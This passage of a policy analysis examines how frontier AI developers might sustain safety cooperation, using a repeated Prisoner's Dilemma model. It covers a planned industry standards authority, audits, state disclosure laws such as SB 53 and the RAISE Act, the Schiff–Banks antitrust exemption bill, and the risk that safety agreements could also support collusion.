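If every developer waited for proof of the others' good conduct, none might ever adopt the stricter standard, even if all were willing. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar but vaguer condition. The company's adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones, but the framework does not specify how much evidence would be enough. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, though it also thinks honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep.

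Anthropic has since done more than its conditional commitments require. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), reports that the company has begun working on its own initiative with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. A rival that judged Anthropic only by the written conditions would therefore underestimate what it is willing to do alone. The evaluators could also help provide the evidence the conditions require, but only if other developers admit them too and let them report what they find.

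## Standards bodies, audits, disclosure laws and antitrust rules

A company's internal evaluators can reassure its rivals only if the rivals trust the rules the evaluators follow and learn the results. In 2026 three leading developers began planning a common body that could write such rules. State legislatures passed disclosure laws, and two senators introduced a bill to let developers coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

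### From Hassabis's proposal to a planned authority

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI. He wanted to model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) instead of creating a new federal agency, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). American brokers regulate themselves through FINRA, but the law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a government commission supervises it.

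Hassabis, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman each published a plan within a five-week period, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. All three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release and a single body to set standards and certify compliance. They disagreed about how much power Washington should have.

李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also called for controls on the speed of frontier development. This is a much larger request than common tests. Antitrust law matters more for Amodei's proposal than for Hassabis's because a limit on pace affects when customers can buy a model, while a testing standard affects how a company checks it.

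OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, The Straits Times reported. The companies had first wanted to share the work with the government. The White House drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. By 24 September, they were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight.

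The authority would have four main functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before deployment
- writing rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- specifying how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- certifying auditors

The planners had not decided whether the authority would also run tests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already runs some, but part of the working group doubts that it has the resources to keep up. The planners had not settled membership either. They did not expect the first assessments to include Meta or most open-weight developers, but the standards might later apply to any developer whose models passed a capability threshold set by the authority.

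According to 金融界, the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to be chief executive. Those under discussion for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI. The working group had not yet contacted some of the people being considered.

The companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and they appear not to have launched by early December. As Stan pointed out, nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers. Without a law like the one behind FINRA, a member could presumably leave and keep selling its models.

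The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September includes independent audits. The headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* suggests that the accord is not legally binding. The White House has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Rivals will be able to see who has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder for them to see what the auditor may examine.

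### What each provision changes in the model

In this example, developers exchange tests on unreleased models, and a developer that cooperates alone takes a large loss. The payoffs T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 1 and −2. The table shows the lowest λ that supports cooperation before and after each of five possible provisions. The sizes of the changes are illustrative.

| Provision | Change in the example | Lowest λ, full information | Cutoff with approximate knowledge |
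|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period before release | T falls from 4 to 3.5 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.67 → 0.64 |
| Escrowed disclosure | S rises from −2 to 0 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.50 |
| Faster audits | A breach surfaces after two rounds instead of four | 0.76 → 0.58 | 0.90 → 0.82 |
| Penalty for leaving | A developer that breaks the agreement first loses 0.5 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.67 → 0.60 |
| Reliable public evidence of patience | Everyone knows that both have λ of at least 0.4 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.40 |

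Under escrow, each developer gives its findings to a third party, which releases both sets only when both are complete. Suppose this cuts the loss from cooperating alone from 3 to 1, the amount a developer spends on its own tests. S then rises from −2 to 0, and the cutoff with approximate knowledge falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The full-information threshold stays at 1/3.

Escrow could also reduce T, since a developer would have to submit its own findings to receive its rival's. Suppose half of the 3 that a developer gains from its rival's cooperation comes from the rival's findings and half from a lower risk of accidents. A defector then gets 2.5 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. The exchange becomes a stag hunt, where doubts about patience alone need not prevent cooperation. The third party would have to check the findings, or a developer could submit a worthless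 report and receive a good one. An auditor certified by the planned authority might check them, but the authority's reported functions do not include exchanging findings between members.

A common testing rule does not necessarily make cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose the rule requires every developer to do at least half of the tests and share the results, and payoffs change in proportion to the work done. In the original example, T falls from 4 to 3.5, P rises from 1 to 2, and S rises from 0 to 1.5. A developer that does only the minimum now gains 0.5 instead of 1, and its punishment is a loss of 1 per round instead of 2. Because both have halved, the full-information threshold stays at 1/3 and the cutoff with approximate knowledge stays at 1/2.

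Two developers that distrust each other still benefit from the rule, because each gets 2 per round instead of 1. But the rule does not make them any more likely to do the other half voluntarily. A rule lowers the patience required for cooperation only if it reduces the gain from defecting by a larger proportion than it reduces the loss from later punishment. A waiting period between testing and release might do this by shortening a defector's head start.

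The value of an audit depends on its timing as well as its frequency. If auditors come once a year on a known date, and the developers exchange tests quarterly, a developer that cheats just after a visit has four rounds before the next one. Deterring it under full information requires a λ of at least 0.76. If auditors instead come unannounced, with a one-in-four chance each quarter, they make the same number of visits on average, but the threshold falls to 0.67. A developer that cheats may escape for more than a year, but it may also be caught after one quarter, and the early loss matters more because the developer discounts later rounds. This assumes that rivals learn what the auditors find and can respond to it, which they cannot do if the report goes only to the audited company's board.

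A penalty F for being the first to break the agreement lowers the full-information threshold to (1 − F)/(3 − F). Combining escrow with a penalty of F = 0.5 lowers the cutoff with approximate knowledge from 2/3 to 1/3, so two fairly modest provisions could restore all the cooperation lost in this example because developers don't know each other's patience. The planned authority could create a penalty by holding a deposit from each member, or by withdrawing a certificate that customers or insurers value. It would have to exempt a member that leaves because another cheated, or joining would become riskier for the developers it most needs.

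Public evidence of patience has the largest effect of any provision in the table because it gives the developers a shared lower bound. When S is −2, a developer with λ = 0.4 needs to be 90% confident in its rival, so the evidence would have to be very good.

### What the state laws reveal

By August 2026 three states had passed laws on frontier safety frameworks, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

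| Law | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York and California duties, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require such audits.

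A published framework gives rivals a shared account of what a developer has promised to test and when it has promised to hold back. SB 53 makes that account somewhat more credible by forbidding materially false statements about how a developer is carrying out its framework. Incident reports are less useful to rivals. In California, they go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential and publishes anonymised summaries once a year. The 15-day reporting deadline is much shorter than a quarterly round, but a rival that reads only the summary may wait many months and still not know which company had the incident.

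SB 53's whistleblower rules protect staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to colleagues responsible for dealing with them. The rules do not clearly cover contact with an outside evaluator such as METR. Such contact was at issue when OpenAI dismissed three researchers.

None of this is much evidence of a developer's patience. The laws do not require a developer to disclose its cash needs, its release schedule or how it weighs a payoff three years away. Compliance is also poor evidence, because an impatient company would publish a framework too if doing so were cheap. The fines are too small to change T much. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity from a violation would probably hurt a developer more than the fine.

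The laws could still support cooperation without revealing anyone's λ. A developer needs confidence that its rival will cooperate, and a legal duty can provide some of that confidence even if the rival is impatient. However, these laws mostly concern a developer's own models. They do not require it to test a rival's model or warn the rival about a newly found flaw, so they set a minimum but leave testing and warnings between rivals voluntary.

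ARI wants the federal government to hold every developer's framework to minimum standards. That would make the frameworks easier to compare, and a rival could no longer meet its obligations with an undemanding one. ARI also says the Trump administration was already regularly blocking the release of frontier models, using criteria it had not specified. Blocking releases presumably reduces the gain from rushing, but a developer that doesn't know the criteria can't tell how much it would gain by skipping a test.

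Hashim and colleagues describe three federal bills that would go further than the states. The SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act and FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before every release of an advanced model. SAFE would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. A developer that could not release a model without passing the tests would take them even if its planning horizon was short.

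Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law, leaving time for six quarterly exchanges. If the law then made the same testing compulsory whatever the developers had done before, the sixth exchange would be a known last round, and by backward induction cooperation in the first five could also break down. To avoid this, the developers would need to continue some voluntary cooperation after that date, such as sharing warnings. The problem is still hypothetical, since SAFE was only a discussion draft in early December.

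### What antitrust law already allows

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing and the division of markets between competitors almost automatically. They judge most other agreements, including many industry standards, under the "rule of reason", by examining each agreement's actual effect on competition.

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025 without a special antitrust exemption, and the Frontier Model Forum's members share warnings without one. Agreements to delay a release carry more antitrust risk because they directly restrict what competitors offer.

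In the model, legal risk lowers R and S just as harm from the tests does. If the chance of a lawsuit lowers a developer's payoff by 0.5 in each round it takes part in, the full-information threshold again rises to 1/2, and the cutoff with approximate knowledge rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

Just Security argues that fear of antitrust law is currently a central reason why AI developers don't collaborate more on these risks, though it accepts that competition and personal rivalries also matter. It says each company is under pressure to release early, so none can take enough time to vet its models unless the others do too, and a firm legal basis would let them agree to do so. Outsiders can't easily check how much of the hesitation comes from the law. Antitrust law did not stop OpenAI and Anthropic from negotiating over mutual tests in 2026, though it may have contributed to the collapse of those talks.

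### The Schiff–Banks bill

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an exemption in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the release, training or development of AI to reduce those risks, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

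The risks include help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control over an AI system, theft by certain foreign states, and self-improvement that could lead to any of these. Most of the jailbreak and sabotage tests from the 2025 exercise would probably qualify, but tests for flattery or factual errors probably would not. Companies that repeated the whole exercise would therefore still rely on ordinary antitrust law for part of it.

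A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct had another purpose. This could be difficult when the same data are used for both safety and product development, as in the 2025 dispute over OpenAI's access to Claude.

Another condition would make cooperation safer for the developer that shares. A company receiving information would be exempt only if it used the information for security and had reasonable internal controls against other uses. A rival that used a shared finding for commercial advantage would then risk losing its legal protection, and that risk would raise S.

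The bill is less helpful for punishing cheats, because it protects information sharing but not boycotts. A single developer that stops sending warnings to a cheat is making its own decision, as in the two-player model. But five developers that agree to cut off a sixth might be organising a boycott, even though a larger group would need the threat of exclusion to keep its members cooperating. An authority that expelled members would face the same difficulty unless a law gave it the power to do so, as the law does for FINRA.

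Representative Bob Latta offered an earlier version in June, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It also required notice to the Federal Trade Commission, and let either agency remove the exemption by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or were otherwise unreasonably anticompetitive. Under the Senate bill, the government could obtain an injunction if the companies failed to prove their case or if it showed that their actions would probably increase security risks overall. Developers could make plans more easily under the Senate bill, because an official's change of mind would not be enough to end their protection.

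The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee on 23 July 2026 (wtfvote.us, *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*). A House version introduced the same day has five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*). Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Antitrust experts were still debating in mid-November whether there should be an exemption, and none appears to have become law by early December.

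### Whether developers need an exemption

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects short answers from antitrust specialists on that debate. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted government guidance. They suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan, and similar opinions from the Federal Trade Commission. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can fix an outdated law, which is an advantage when AI is changing so quickly.

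However, a business review letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, who can sue for three times their losses. One of the specialists also raised a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose rules stopped members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court rejected this as a defence for suppressing competition. Developers that agreed to slow down for safety might have to make much the same argument.

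Guidance is therefore probably enough for exchanging test results, since companies have already shared them without an exemption and customers lose little. The case for a statute is stronger for agreed delays. Those agreements could also do the most damage if the companies' motives were bad, so the notice requirement and the burden of proof are worth keeping even if they discourage some honest cooperation.

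Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. 李 reports a related worry among critics of the planned standards authority, that it could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-weight developers that have no part in writing its rules. Newcomers lack the billions of dollars of revenue over which a large company can spread the cost of an audit. Exempting models below a capability threshold would help small developers, but incumbents would still influence where the threshold is set and what happens to anyone who reaches it.

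The model partly supports this suspicion. Cooperation is easier with fewer developers, so incumbents that keep newcomers out may make their own safety agreement more stable. Excluding newcomers would then serve both their commercial interest and their stated safety goals, so an outsider can't tell from the safety argument which one motivates them. Public criteria, seats for outsiders and government supervision would reduce the danger. One of the Chamber's respondents went further and called for regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown that their incentives would not keep frontier AI safe.

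### Patience also sustains collusion

Cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma need not benefit anyone but the players. Economists use the same model to explain cartels, where cooperating means keeping prices high. The conditions that make a safety agreement last, including frequent contact, quick detection of violations and credible punishment, could also help developers agree on prices or delay better products.

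A safety exchange can even make price collusion possible where it was not before. Suppose two developers could also fix prices, that undercutting the agreed price would gain 3 at once, and that the price war afterwards would lose 2 in every later round. Price-fixing alone requires

2λ/(1 − λ) ≥ 3,

which means a λ of at least 0.6. The safety exchange alone requires only 1/3. Now suppose that a breach of either agreement ends both. A developer that breaks both gains 4 now and loses 4 in every later round, so the two agreements together hold if λ is at least 0.5. Developers with λ = 0.55 could not sustain the price agreement by itself, but they can if undercutting the price would also cost them their rival's safety findings. Bernheim and Whinston analysed this kind of link between markets in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990).

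Agreements on pace are harder to police than agreements on price, because the same delay can be both a safety measure and a way to keep selling an old model. The Schiff–Banks bill expressly rules out price-fixing and market division only under its information-sharing clause. For agreed delays, it relies on requiring an exclusive security purpose and notice to the Justice Department. That notice would be confidential, so customers and excluded rivals could not use it to check whether the delay matched the stated risk. A delay that ends when the developers pass a named test would be easier to defend than one with no end date.

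The developers could lower the antitrust risk by exchanging findings through an independent body that passes on safety results but not prices, costs or launch plans. However, launch plans and finances are also some of the best evidence of how patient a developer is. If two companies privately compared cash needs and release schedules to learn each other's planning horizons, they would be exchanging the kind of information that antitrust authorities associate with cartels. A public document such as Anthropic's stock-market filing is safer because customers and regulators can read it too.
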